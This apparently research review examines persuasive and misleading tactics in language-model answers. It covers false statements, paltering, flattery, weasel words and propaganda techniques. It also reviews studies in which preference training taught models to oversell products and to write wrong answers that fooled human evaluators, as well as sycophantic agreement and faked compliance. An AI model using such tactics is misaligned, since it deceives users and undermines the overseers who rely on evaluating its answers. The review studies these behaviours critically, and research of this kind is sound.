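Jones and colleagues used the February 2025 version of GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in the fourth. The table compares the two models on the questions both discussed.

| Tactic | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, all positions | 40% | 8% |
| Misleading statements, false positions | 66% | 84% |
| False statements, false positions | 97% | 96% |
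| Open concessions, false positions | 4.6% | 0% |

The newer model used much less flattery but made more misleading statements, so a study that coded only one of these tactics would have concluded that manipulation fell or rose depending on which tactic it coded.

Differences in how often the models conceded can explain at most about five of the 18 percentage points by which misleading statements rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-5 never conceded, so it may have spent more of each conversation defending the wrong answer and had more opportunities to mislead. The five-point limit assumes that none of the conversations in which GPT-4.5 conceded contained a misleading statement.

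Other differences between the experiments are harder to rule out. GPT-4.5 talked to undergraduates averaging about 21 years old, while GPT-5 talked to adults recruited online, averaging 37. Everyone who talked to GPT-5 learned the right answer after each conversation, while many of those who talked to GPT-4.5 did not. Some GPT-4.5 advisers were wrong in all of the first four conversations, but no GPT-5 advisers were. Participants who have just learned that an adviser misled them may argue differently, which could change the adviser's tactics.

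The coding is also uncertain, because Jones and colleagues validated it only on conversations with GPT-4.5. The fall in flattery is probably real, since GPT-5.5 would have had to miss four-fifths of the conversations with flattery to report 8% if the true rate were still 40%. The rise in misleading statements is smaller and depends on the least reliable code. These results don't show that models are generally becoming less flattering but more misleading.

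### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, other participants also acted as advisers and were assigned positions in the same way. People defending the right answer made false statements far more often than GPT-5 did.

| Assigned position | GPT-5: conversations with a false statement | People: conversations with a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4.8% | 35% |
| False | 96% | 88% |
| All positions in the fourth experiment | about 34% | 49% |

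The 34% is an estimate based on GPT-5 defending the right answer in about two-thirds of its conversations. Jones and colleagues publish similar overall rates for models (51%) and people (49%), but the figure for models also includes the earlier experiments, in which a larger share of the assigned positions were false.

GPT-5's unnecessary false statements were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. People tended to invent whole facts, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The researchers couldn't tell whether these were honest mistakes or attempts to strengthen the case. People also included more falsehoods than GPT-5, even though their messages were much shorter.

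GPT-5 made false statements 20 times as often when defending wrong answers as when defending right ones, while people made them only 2.5 times as often. A false statement was therefore a much stronger sign of a wrong answer when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from a person.

GPT-5 used analogies, flattery, acknowledgement, general principles and mathematics more often than people did. People acknowledged the other person's view in 25% of conversations, appealed to principles in 8%, used analogies in 4% and flattered in 3%. GPT-5's longer messages could explain some of this difference.

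### Assigned falsehoods and natural errors

A model instructed to defend a wrong answer can usually give the right one if asked. Jones and colleagues point out that their experiments therefore confound whether a position is true with whether the model would normally take it, because the model's usual answer was the true one. The experiments contain no natural errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer without being told to, for comparison.

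The concessions show that the models were often arguing against a correct answer they could produce. In 14 of the 119 conversations where a model conceded, the participant already agreed with the assigned wrong answer, and the model corrected them anyway. A model that had arrived at the wrong answer by itself would be less likely to do this.

The human advisers provide a partial check because they answered every question before learning which side to defend. They argued against their own initial answer 48% of the time. When they defended a true position, there was no detectable difference in how often they made false statements between those who had initially answered correctly and those who hadn't (odds ratio 0.87, p = 0.55). This suggests that an adviser's own view may matter less than the assigned position, at least for false statements. It is weak evidence about models, which may not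 argue as people do.

The gap in mathematics seems especially unlikely to carry over to natural errors. A model told to defend a falsehood may avoid a calculation that would expose it, but one that has made an arithmetic mistake can show the faulty calculation in full. Misleading omissions could also differ, because a model can't deliberately withhold a fact it doesn't have. False statements will be common in both cases, since a wrong answer is a false statement.

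Persuasion experiments with true and false conditions often provide little evidence of how tactics differ between correct and incorrect answers because they measure effects on readers instead of counting tactics. In an early example, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), GPT-3 completed "This is true because" and "This is false because" for news headlines and trivia statements, producing honest and deceptive explanations of the same kinds of statements. The researchers then tested how the headline explanations changed the beliefs of 1,192 people. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and prompting it to complete a false explanation assigns the error very directly.

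Newer experiments have examined the factual claims in more detail. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) calculates the share of each conversation's checkable claims that were rated above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) counts such claims in conversations with both models and people. These measures are useful for comparing the accuracy or information density of arguments, but they can't show how tactics differ between correct and incorrect answers, because many political positions have no right answer.

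### Hedging when a model is wrong

The best evidence on natural errors concerns hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They collected the answers on 30 and 31 May 2026. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about "this chief".

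The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest. Two of the researchers coded each answer's wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). The table gives the share of attempted answers coded as hedged.

| Version of the question | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged |
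|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Incomplete | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Both | 24.7% | 11.1% |

Wrong answers were more than twice as likely as correct ones to contain a hedge, but 75.3% of them contained none. The unhedged share of wrong answers ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Across the five models, only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive wording, and most were plain statements that looked much like correct answers.

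Hedging was therefore a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would be worded less confidently only 56% of the time, counting half of the ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference in hedging remained after Sadi and colleagues adjusted for the question and the model (odds ratio 2.45), so harder questions probably don't account for all of it.

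This result makes a count of weasel words hard to interpret. A coder who marked every "might" as a weasel word would find more of them in the wrong answers, but the extra hedges would be a small but useful warning of uncertainty. Removing them could make the wrong answers more misleading.

The two raters initially agreed only moderately on how to code the wording (κ = 0.498). They reread the definitions, coded it again and agreed perfectly, but this second round doesn't show how well new coders would agree. The researchers found that both raters had scored many requests for clarification as wrong answers. They reclassified 247 clarification requests and refusals, nearly all of them responses to incomplete questions. Counting replies with phrases such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as errors would probably have made hedging look like a better sign of a wrong answer than it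 was.

Word counts are much less informative without a comparison group. *VisionTrap* (2025) examined how models explained their answers to unanswerable questions about images. It reports 2,033 uses of "is" and 739 of "are" as confident language, compared with 222 of "suggests", 166 of "could" and 123 of "likely". But "is" appears in almost any English explanation, including cautious ones. The confident word "shows" appeared 142 times, fewer than "suggests". The counts also come only from unanswerable questions, so they can't show whether the models would have sounded less certain when they were right.

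In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) have data that could help show whether tactics differ between correct and incorrect answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and human persuaders tried to steer people towards answers in a quiz, with the right or wrong answer assigned at random for each question. Claude used fewer hedges than the human persuaders and more words such as "completely" and "totally". This analysis compares models with people and does not separate arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones.

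The quiz results suggest that readers did not easily recognise Claude's wrong arguments. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and fell by a similar amount, 15.1 points, to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Any differences in Claude's wording were not enough to prevent this drop, though participants may have overlooked some useful signs.

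### Models that defend their own answers

A short factual answer has little room for persuasion, and persuasive tactics may appear only after someone challenges the answer. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who questioned a model's business analyses. The model added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering, even when its analysis was wrong. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model also gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested.

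This is closer to ordinary use than assigning the model a falsehood to defend, because the model was defending its own answer. But the model might use these tactics whenever it is challenged, whether its answer is right or wrong. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 escalate their persuasion when challenged. To link the tactics to errors, researchers would need to record how the model responds when people challenge its correct analyses in the same way.

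The education writer Stephen Downes doubts that the business task had a correct answer, in which case nobody could sort the responses by correctness. He notes that the model was GPT-4 from 2023, and argues that defending an answer is a natural response to a request to validate it. The study is a reason to examine disputed answers, but it doesn't show that these tactics are more common in wrong ones.

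### Signs a reader could use

False and misleading statements are the tactics that differ most between right and wrong positions, but they are also the hardest for ordinary readers to use as warnings. Readers have to know the facts to recognise a false statement, and often need to know what the model omitted to recognise a misleading one. Flattery and appeals to authority are easier to see, but there is no good evidence that they are more common in support of wrong answers. Hedging is also easy to see, but readers who relied on it as a warning would miss most of the errors in the Sadi study.

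When a question clearly has a numerical solution, the absence of mathematics might help a reader spot an incorrect answer. If the answer does include a calculation, the reader would still have to check it, because a model can present a wrong calculation as neatly as a correct one. Acknowledgement is an even less useful sign, since the models used it in about half of the conversations in which they defended the truth.

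None of these studies of natural errors compares how often flattery, empty rhetoric, paltering or appeals to authority occur in right and wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues have released their models' answers, so other researchers could code them for more tactics. But they told the models to answer concisely, which probably left little rhetoric to find. Longer explanations, with follow-up questions that challenge right and wrong answers equally, would be a better test.

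Some of the missing comparisons for assigned positions would need no new experiment. Liu and colleagues collected about 7,000 chats with Claude and DeepSeek and know which side each model had to defend. Comparing hedges and expressions of complete certainty between the two sides would show whether the models expressed more or less confidence when they argued for a wrong answer.

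## Tactics before and after preference training

Preference training could make a model use misleading tactics more often or more convincingly, but a prevalence figure would show only a change in frequency. Two groups of researchers have compared models before and after this training under controlled conditions. One measured how many wrong answers people accepted, and the other counted tactics.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

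Wen and colleagues produced the first controlled evidence in 2024. In their reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on correct solutions. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning, making two versions of the reading model with different reward models. One reward model was trained to predict the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming reward was the crude score based on the two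 simplest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and ten students to evaluate the programs, using 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
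|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three comparisons. The last two columns cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. Guessing between the two reading answers would mean accepting about half of the wrong ones, so the evaluators did slightly better than guessing before training and clearly worse after it.

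The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes for reading answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). In each comparison, at least 71% of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise correctness directly. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning. But giving the original judges more time did not prevent the problem. One of the two reward models had learned from people with no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers to reading questions rose by about 24 points with both.

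### Tactics described but not counted

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out why the trained models were more convincing. On the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model fabricated evidence. The trained model's fabrications were more persuasive than the starting model's, which were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model supplied apparent quotations with named researchers, dates and sums of money. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

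The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model could begin by defending answer A and finish by defending B, which revealed the mistake. Both models committed causal fallacies, but the trained model's were harder to notice. The trained model also selected fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked them against the text.

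The researchers did not count any of these tactics, so their results can't show whether fabrication or cherry-picking became more common. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong answers contained fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators accepted 25 of those 60 before and 45 after. The prevalence of fabrication would be 60% both times, so someone who only counted tactics would conclude that training had made no difference.

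They did count some features of the programs. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Evaluators then had to rely on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. In one published example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

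### Four tactics counted in Llama's answers

In 2025, Liang and colleagues counted tactics in the outputs of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They first checked the models' answers about whether the cheapest Marketplace product had the feature a customer wanted. The table gives the share of answers claiming that it did.

| Feature in the model's private table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
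|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The trained models were right more often when the feature was present, mainly because nearly all their answers were yes. With equal numbers of scenarios in the three groups, Llama-3-8b described the feature correctly in about 71% of answers before training and 44% after.

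The Bullshit Index, which rises as a model's claims depend less on its measured beliefs, increased by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1 after preference training (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model less likely to report what it believed, rather than more confused about the products.

All four tactics also became more common. The table gives the reported increases, with those for BullshitEval and the political prompts coming from Llama-3-8b.

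| Tactic | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

These increases are probably in percentage points. The text gives them as "57.8%" and so on without the starting rates, so they could also be relative increases. But the accompanying charts plot each tactic as a share of answers, and if the figures are percentage points, the increase in unverified claims is close to the 56-point and 64-point rises in Llama-3-8b's unsupported claims about features. It is best not to calculate a prevalence after training from these increases alone.

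The ranking of the tactics depends heavily on the prompts. Paltering rose most on Marketplace and least on the other two sets, where weasel words rose most. The researchers had trained the models on Marketplace scenarios, so the large increases there show how the models behaved on new examples of the same sales task. The increases of about 4 to 10 points on the other two sets are better evidence that the change carried over to other subjects, although BullshitEval also includes many sales roles.

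Llama-3-8b used more weasel words after training, but it conveyed uncertainty about unspecified features less often, in 9.7% of answers compared with 62.3% before. In one example, a customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a feature that improves contrast and colour. The private table didn't specify this for any of them. Before training, the model wrote that it had no information and was "not certain". After training, it wrote that two of the televisions were "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the requirement.

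Both answers contain "might", but the earlier one uses most of its hedges to warn the customer that the information is missing, while the later one uses them to recommend products without evidence. The prevalence figures don't measure this change.

### What the starting models had already learned

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes how they trained the models. It gives the starting models only as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Meta released each in a base version and a chat version, and had already used preference training on the chat versions.

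The models' responses before the experimental training suggest that the researchers used the chat versions. A typical response begins "I'd be happy to help you with that", answers the question and offers further help, which a base model would not do reliably. Before this training, Llama-3-8b also refused 62% of requests on a privacy test that asked for people's email addresses, and a base model would be unlikely to refuse so often. The researchers could instead have fine-tuned the base versions themselves, since they describe supervised fine-tuning as the usual first stage, but this would not easily explain the refusals.

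If the models were the chat versions, they had already had general preference training, and the results show what happened after a second, much narrower round. In that case, we can learn little from the figures about the effect of Meta's original training. The figures would also mean that, after Meta's training, the models claimed that a product had a feature it lacked in fewer than a fifth of answers, and did so in most answers only after the additional training on sales conversations.

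The comparison by Wen and colleagues is clearer in this respect, at least for the reading task, because their model had only supervised fine-tuning between the raw base version and the experiment. It is therefore better evidence about a first round of preference training, although it includes no tactic counts.

### A reward for immediate satisfaction

The feedback that trained the Llama models came from Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. The model played a customer who had consulted the chatbots of two online stores, and chose the store with the more satisfactory service before finding out whether the product had the feature the customer needed. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such choices for training in each setting.

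This arrangement strongly favoured saying yes. The simulated customer had instructions to give top marks for accurate information and the lowest marks for misleading information, but it couldn't see the product table. A false claim that a cheap television had 8K resolution therefore looked both accurate and very welcome.

As a check on the simulation, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority chose the same store as the model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish how often the majority and the model would agree in general, since the Wilson interval for ten out of ten runs from 72% to 100%.

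Liang and colleagues then had the customer judge the store only after learning whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement. They call this method hindsight simulation. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b with an algorithm that used a reward model. Both scores run from −1 to 1. The benefit score is −1 if the customer chose a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they chose the cheapest suitable product.

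| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning whether the product was suitable | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With DPO, immediate feedback gave a benefit of −0.51 and hindsight feedback again gave 0.18. The algorithm affected how much harm the training did, but the timing of the feedback mattered more.

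A test with 200 people supports this. They used versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO, and at first were about equally satisfied with the model trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). After they learned whether their purchases were suitable, satisfaction with the immediate-feedback model fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the hindsight model barely changed (3.71).

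These experiments are strong evidence against the general claim that preference training makes models mislead people, because the result depended largely on what the evaluator knew. The harmful setup is still realistic, since many products collect ratings straight after a conversation, but developers who train on a mix of tasks and check facts would reward overselling less.

The hindsight-trained Llama-2-7b still told one customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The simulated customer never learned about products it didn't buy, so the feedback didn't penalise this false claim. In their later study, Liang and colleagues coded the four tactics only for the starting models and those trained on immediate feedback, so it is unknown whether hindsight training reduced paltering overall or moved it to facts the customer would never discover.

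### Length, coding errors and model size

Longer answers could account for some of the increases, since Liang and colleagues report how many answers contain each tactic without adjusting for length. In the four before-and-after examples from Marketplace, the answer after training is longer in three and shorter in one.

Longer answers are unlikely to explain the large Marketplace increases. If paltering began at 20% and each stretch of text had an independent chance of containing it, answers would have to become almost seven times as long for the rate to rise by 57.8 points. The published examples grew by much less. Length could account for much of the change on BullshitEval and the political prompts, because a ten-point increase needs far less extra text. Under the same assumption, a tactic that began at 50% would reach 60% if answers became about a third longer.

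Coding errors, too, could more easily explain the small increases than the large rise in paltering. OpenAI's o3-mini coded all the answers, and the researchers compared its labels with people's on only 30 answers, all from BullshitEval. To produce the whole increase in paltering, its false-alarm rate would have had to rise by at least 58 points between the two sets of answers. This is unlikely, especially since the claims about product features, which the researchers could check against a known table, changed in the same direction. Increases of 4 to 10 points could come from a much smaller change in how o3-mini coded answers with a sales-like style.

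The published error bars for the Marketplace increases come from repeating the evaluation five times. They do not include variation between training runs, so a second training run on the same data could have produced a larger or smaller change.

All the models in these two experiments have seven or eight billion parameters, and Meta and DeepSeek released them in 2023 and 2024. Neither experiment has a known replication on a current model. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes and so have fewer to defend, or it might be better at working out what an evaluator can't check. The existing results don't show which effect would be larger.

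### Which tactics reward models favour

An increase in a tactic after training does not show that the reward model gave higher scores for that tactic. In Marketplace, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose along with all four tactics. The simulated customer's ratings may have depended only on whether the answer said that a cheap product had the right feature, not on the praise or vague wording.

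To separate these explanations, researchers could take a set of answers, add or remove one tactic at a time, and record how the reward model's score changes. They would need to keep length constant, because reward models can give long answers higher scores. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led a language model to write longer, worse answers. That result and people's tendency to approve assertive answers make it plausible that reward models give higher scores to padding and unverified claims, but the experiment didn't measure how any of the four tactics affects the score.

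A model may pick up a habit that no evaluator specifically rewarded. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined how the preference data for OLMo-3-7B affected its tendency to go along with a user's view. The data included 125,000 pairs of answers in which a simple rule determined the preferred answer and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 chose it. Training on only the rule-based pairs produced more of this agreement than training on only the GPT-4.1 pairs, an effect the paper's title attributes to neutral data. Examining what a reward model scores highly might therefore miss some of the ways preference training changes a model's rhetoric.

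### Checkpoints from each stage of training

Several 2026 studies used published checkpoints to track behaviours related to the tactics through training. Their results suggest that preference training is an important stage, but that other stages matter too.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident hallucinations (wrong answers that passed its threshold for high confidence) in Tülu 3 8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table's base-model figures are calculated from the reported 13.7-fold increase between the base and final models.

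| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 62 | about 0.28% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 1.16% |
| After DPO | 621 | 2.79% |
| After training on verifiable rewards | 852 | 3.83% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference training, caused the largest proportional increase in errors, about fourfold. DPO added the largest number of errors (363). The final stage added another 231, even though it rewarded only answers that passed an automatic check. Comparing only the base and final models could have misled readers into attributing the whole increase to human approval.

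These errors differ from unverified claims because *The Alignment Paradox* measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave to its possible outputs, which readers can't see. A model can give its next word a probability near 1 while writing a sentence full of hedges.

Agreement with the user is closer to a tactic, although a model can agree without flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled after DPO and persisted through training on verifiable rewards. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how a user's stated opinion changed the answers of models from four open training pipelines. In all four, the opinion had a larger effect after the later training stages. The effect rose most at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points.

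The same study tested adding "right?" to a question. None of the open checkpoints showed detectable resistance to it, while recent frontier models did. The study suggests that the developers of those models use a training step missing from the open recipes, but it could not identify the step. Results from open checkpoints may therefore describe older commercial chatbots better than current ones.

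Evidence on rhetorical style is mixed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses the figure in which a writer rejects one description for a grander one, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." It cites a large comparison of human and model texts in which instruction-tuned models differed more from people in grammar and rhetorical style than base models did. The comparison does not separate the effects of individual training stages, and it covers style in general rather than this figure alone.

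*Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin version of the same figure in answers from 12 open checkpoints of about seven or eight billion parameters (five base models, five with supervised fine-tuning and two with DPO). On matching tasks, the checkpoints used it between 0 and 1.41 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in human texts and between 2.38 and 8.68 in commercial models' answers. Ten of the 12 checkpoints were below 0.5, so ordinary fine-tuning and DPO do not seem enough to produce frequent use of the figure. The commercial models' higher rates probably come from something else in their size, data or later training.

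*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference between fine-tuned and DPO checkpoints in how often they faked compliance with harmful requests, but it compared so few models that it could have missed a modest difference.

No known study has coded a set of rhetorical tactics at every stage from the base model onwards. The counts of a single rhetorical figure in Mandarin come closest, but most of those models had no DPO checkpoint. Many studies of sycophancy produce little text to code. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), for example, scores each model on 81 versions of every multiple-choice question, most of which name a right or wrong answer.

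The models for a full series are already available. *Represented but misread* lists three lines of training that start from the same OLMo 3 7B base model. One produces a conversational model, another produces a reasoning model, and the third applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. If unverified claims became equally common in all three, preference training would be a poor explanation for the increase. If they rose mainly at the DPO stage of the conversational line, the evidence that preference training causes the increase would be much stronger than it is now.

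Base models would be the hardest part of such a study because they may continue a question instead of answering it, and excluding those failures could make the remaining answers unrepresentative. The problem seems manageable with suitable prompts. In *Not X, but When*, 12 checkpoints each received 1,061 prompts and together gave 12,518 valid answers, about 98% of the possible total.

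## Which tactics are most frequent and which mislead most

No known study has applied all the main coding schemes to the same answers, so nobody can yet rank the tactics overall. The table instead lists the leading tactics in each setting.

| Setting | Models | Unit | Coder | Sample | Leading tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion questions (Liang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B (all 2024) | Answer | o3-mini | 3,000 prompts | Weasel words, from 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83% (GPT-4o-mini) |
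| Conspiracy questions asked in bad faith (Liang and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B | Answer | o3-mini | Apparently 170 prompts about 17 theories | Weasel words, 91% and 69% |
| Persuasive conversations with a model (Jones and colleagues) | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 (2025) | Conversation | GPT-5.5 | About 2,950 conversations | Acknowledgement 57%, false statements 51%, mathematics 45% |
| The same, with a human adviser (Jones and colleagues) | None | Conversation | GPT-5.5 | 614 conversations | False statements 49%, acknowledgement 25%, misleading statements 25% |
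| Propaganda written on request (Jose and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Mistral Small 3 (2025) | Count per article | RoBERTa classifiers | Apparently about 100 articles per model | Loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving, all above human levels |
| Real conversations rated as likely to distort the user's beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | Mostly Claude 4.5 models (December 2025) | Conversation | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7,200 conversations | Flattering agreement |

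The rates in different rows aren't comparable because the studies used different units, coders and lists of codes. Each tactic ranks first only among the codes that the researchers chose to count.

### Political answers

Weasel words were the most common of the four bullshit codes for all five models that Liang and colleagues tested on political prompts. The 3,000 opinion prompts seem to consist of about 150 statements in 20 formats each, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,000 unrelated prompts would. Even so, the 47-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini is too large to be sampling error. The 91% figure is less certain because it comes from questions about only 17 theories.

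A high rate of weasel words on opinion questions may partly reflect neutrality. "Some economists support a higher minimum wage, while others expect job losses" is a fair summary of a disagreement, but o3-mini's instructions listed "some" as a weasel word. Developers often want models to avoid taking sides on politics, and this coding would count against models that do so. Vague wording is harder to defend in answers about conspiracy theories, where the evidence often supports a firm denial.

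The scheme also has no code for loaded language, and the researchers did not count agreement with the user. A model that adopted the user's politics in plain, confident sentences could therefore score low on all four codes.

### Persuasive conversations

Across models and human advisers combined, Jones and colleagues found acknowledgement in 52% of conversations, false statements in 51%, mathematics in 39% and appeals to authority in 6%.

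False statements rank so high because about half of the positions assigned to the models were false. If only 5% had been false and the tactic rates for each kind of position had stayed the same, the most frequent tactics would have been mathematics (about 56%) and acknowledgement (about 52%), with false statements at about 11% and misleading ones at about 8%.

The models' use of mathematics and other content strategies varied greatly between questions, but their use of social strategies such as acknowledgement and flattery hardly varied. The figure for acknowledgement is therefore more likely to hold for other subjects than the figures for content strategies, at least when a model is trying to change someone's mind.

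Even acknowledgement may not have been the most common strategy, because the published tags leave out plain reasoning, concrete examples and specific facts. A model arguing about physics would probably use them in at least half of its conversations.

### Propaganda written on request

Jose and colleagues gave three models a thesis taken from a news article and asked for a persuasive article with "propaganda-style messaging". Their document classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. They then compared how many times each technique appeared in these articles and in human-written propaganda.

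| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More than humans | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | No clear difference | About twice as much |
| Name calling | No clear difference | About a third as much | About half as much |

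These comparisons with human writers don't show which techniques are most frequent in model outputs, because a technique that is rare in human propaganda could be three times as frequent in model outputs and still be rare.

The difference in name calling is interesting because name calling was the second most common technique in the 2019 news corpus. Llama and Mistral seem to have used alarm and exaggeration more than insults, perhaps because their developers trained them not to abuse people. The prompt could also explain the difference. It specified a "passionate and urgent tone" and "bold and assertive claims", which invite loaded language and exaggeration, but it did not include instructions to attack anyone.

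The human articles came from news outlets whose writers had no such instructions, so the researchers compared models told to be extreme with people writing normally. They also compared counts per article without adjusting for length. The same sentence could count under several techniques. For instance, GPT-4o's "it is a matter of survival for our democracy", one of their examples of flag-waving, could also be classed as exaggeration or an appeal to fear.

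The most important omission is cherry-picking, also called card stacking. The models were prompted to present only facts that supported the assigned viewpoint, so nearly every article that followed the prompt should contain selective evidence, but none of the classifiers covered it. The five reported techniques make up about 68% of the labelled instances in the news corpus, but that corpus also left out cherry-picking.

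The results cover only models that complied with the request. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and leaving them out makes models in general appear to use more propaganda.

### How the prompt changes the ranking

Liang and colleagues also counted the four codes in BullshitEval answers when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or created a conflict of interest between the user and an institution. The table gives the changes they report, which are probably in percentage points.

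| Tactic | Step-by-step reasoning | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Rose (GPT-4o-mini +20.9) | Rose (GPT-4o-mini +16.0) |
| Paltering | Rose (GPT-4o-mini +11.5) | Rose (GPT-4o-mini +9.7) |
| Unverified claims | Rose most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (+16.4), fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | Rose (Claude 3.5 Sonnet +26.7, GPT-4o-mini +26.1) |
| Weasel words | Fell for most models, rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose (Claude 3.5 Sonnet +13.9) |

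A conflict of interest would understandably increase all four tactics, since an assistant that also works for a seller has a reason to hide a product's faults. The effect of reasoning is more surprising. The extra steps may help a model plan a better sales pitch in scenarios where its role is to sell something. Reasoning could also have made the answers longer, giving each tactic more chances to appear. GPT-4o-mini was not trained to reason before answering, so the result may not apply to the many newer models that are.

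The tactic with the largest of these increases didn't necessarily become the most common. o3-mini found weasel words in at least 24 of the 30 BullshitEval answers in its validation sample. If the full set was similar, weasel words could rise by at most 20 percentage points, while a rarer tactic could rise much more and still be less common.

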